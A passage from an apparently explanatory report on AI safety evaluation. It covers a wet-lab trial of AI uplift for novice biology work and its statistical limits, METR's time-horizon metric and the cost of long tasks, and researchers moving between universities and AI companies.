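| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the people with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and generally got further through the steps. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

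The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks and 40% of the AI group. With so few successes in either group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose a reader had thought it 30% likely that AI doubled the odds, and then heard only that the trial had found no significant difference. Allowing for a 5% rate of false alarms, she should still think it

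0.30 × 0.64 / (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

likely. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

The results came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Epoch AI lists six record-setting models from that interval, so a government that wanted to know whether the newest model could help a beginner make a virus had results only for models at least six releases behind. No comparable laboratory trial of models from 2026 is known to have followed.

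The trial still changed some people's minds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. It is impossible to tell whether the results or the other forecasts had more influence. A change in forecasts also doesn't mean that a company or government will act differently.

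Eight days later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave one reason to be cautious about reassuring laboratory results. It found that on biology tasks done at a computer, beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet, and even some experts. The remaining obstacle seems to be manual skill, which may matter less as more laboratories automate their equipment.

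In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The money came from two charities, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. A public funder could easily have afforded it. The author thought the main shortage was of people who could organise such a study, and proposed running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker written tests that companies can repeat for each model.

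The proposal is only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release, which excludes open-weight ones.

### Tasks that outgrow the test

METR, which lives on charitable donations, also created one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve through the results:

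p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs to complete it, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

METR estimated that GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. By that May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Long horizons are hard to tell apart using shorter tasks. If b is 1 in the formula, a model with a 20-hour horizon should complete 71% of eight-hour tasks and one with a 100-hour horizon should complete 93%, so a model that completed eight out of ten could easily have either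 horizon.

METR needs longer tasks, and these are expensive. Suppose it wants three skilled people to do each task, at $100 an hour:

| Length of task | Cost of timing one task | Cost of timing fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $50 | $2,500 |
| 8 hours | $2,400 | $120,000 |
| 40 hours | $12,000 | $600,000 |

Some people will give up or fail, so METR would have to hire more than three people. Somebody also has to design each task, make sure it can be done, and find a way to score the result. A program can check a ten-minute repair, but an expert may need hours to judge a week's work. If METR publishes the tasks, the answers may end up in future models' training data.

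The work would not stay useful for long. If time horizons double about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in a little over five months. METR might spend much of that time finding and paying the workers. A larger budget would help METR run more tasks in parallel, but timing a month-long project would still take at least a month.

### Researchers who leave and researchers who stay

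METR's task set and the biology trial both depended on skilled people, and companies compete for the same people. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies, where they can use models months ahead of the public ones. They write that the typical OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Academics who stay at universities give up this help as well as a company salary.

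Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $100 million or more. A single $100 million package is nearly three times the first funding round of Britain's Alignment Project. Few safety researchers will receive that much, but even ordinary company salaries are well above university pay. According to Stanford HAI, universities also lack the computing power, data and software engineers to train students in building large models.

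Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, was drawn to OpenAI by more than pay. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, he wrote that his university had supported him well but that large-scale research there was hard and getting harder. Higher academic salaries would not have solved that problem. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues against competing on pay, which would concentrate money on a few stars. It proposes instead that universities support researchers at every level, partly by giving junior ones AI tools that make up for their lack of resources.

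People who stay outside AI companies often do so because of what they can say publicly. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people choosing between working inside and outside a company, notes that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research influence the public debate as well as testing models. A warning is also easier to believe from someone with no stake in the company. CACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* describes advantages of working in both at once, since an academic with a company affiliation gets computing power, data and better pay. However, she may also find it harder to criticise the company.

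Researchers can leave a university and still do open research. Evans worked at Oxford before he founded his non-profit, and according to MATS's *Owain Evans*, he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, some of whom work at AI companies. MATS led 48 of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count, more than any other organisation on the list.

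Companies also train outsiders. The Anthropic Fellows programme, for example, pays them to do safety research with guidance from Anthropic staff. This adds to the published research and gives newcomers experience they could hardly get at a university. It also lets Anthropic choose the mentors and get to know promising researchers before other employers do. The conference data show which programmes produced papers, but not how many fellows later joined an AI company.
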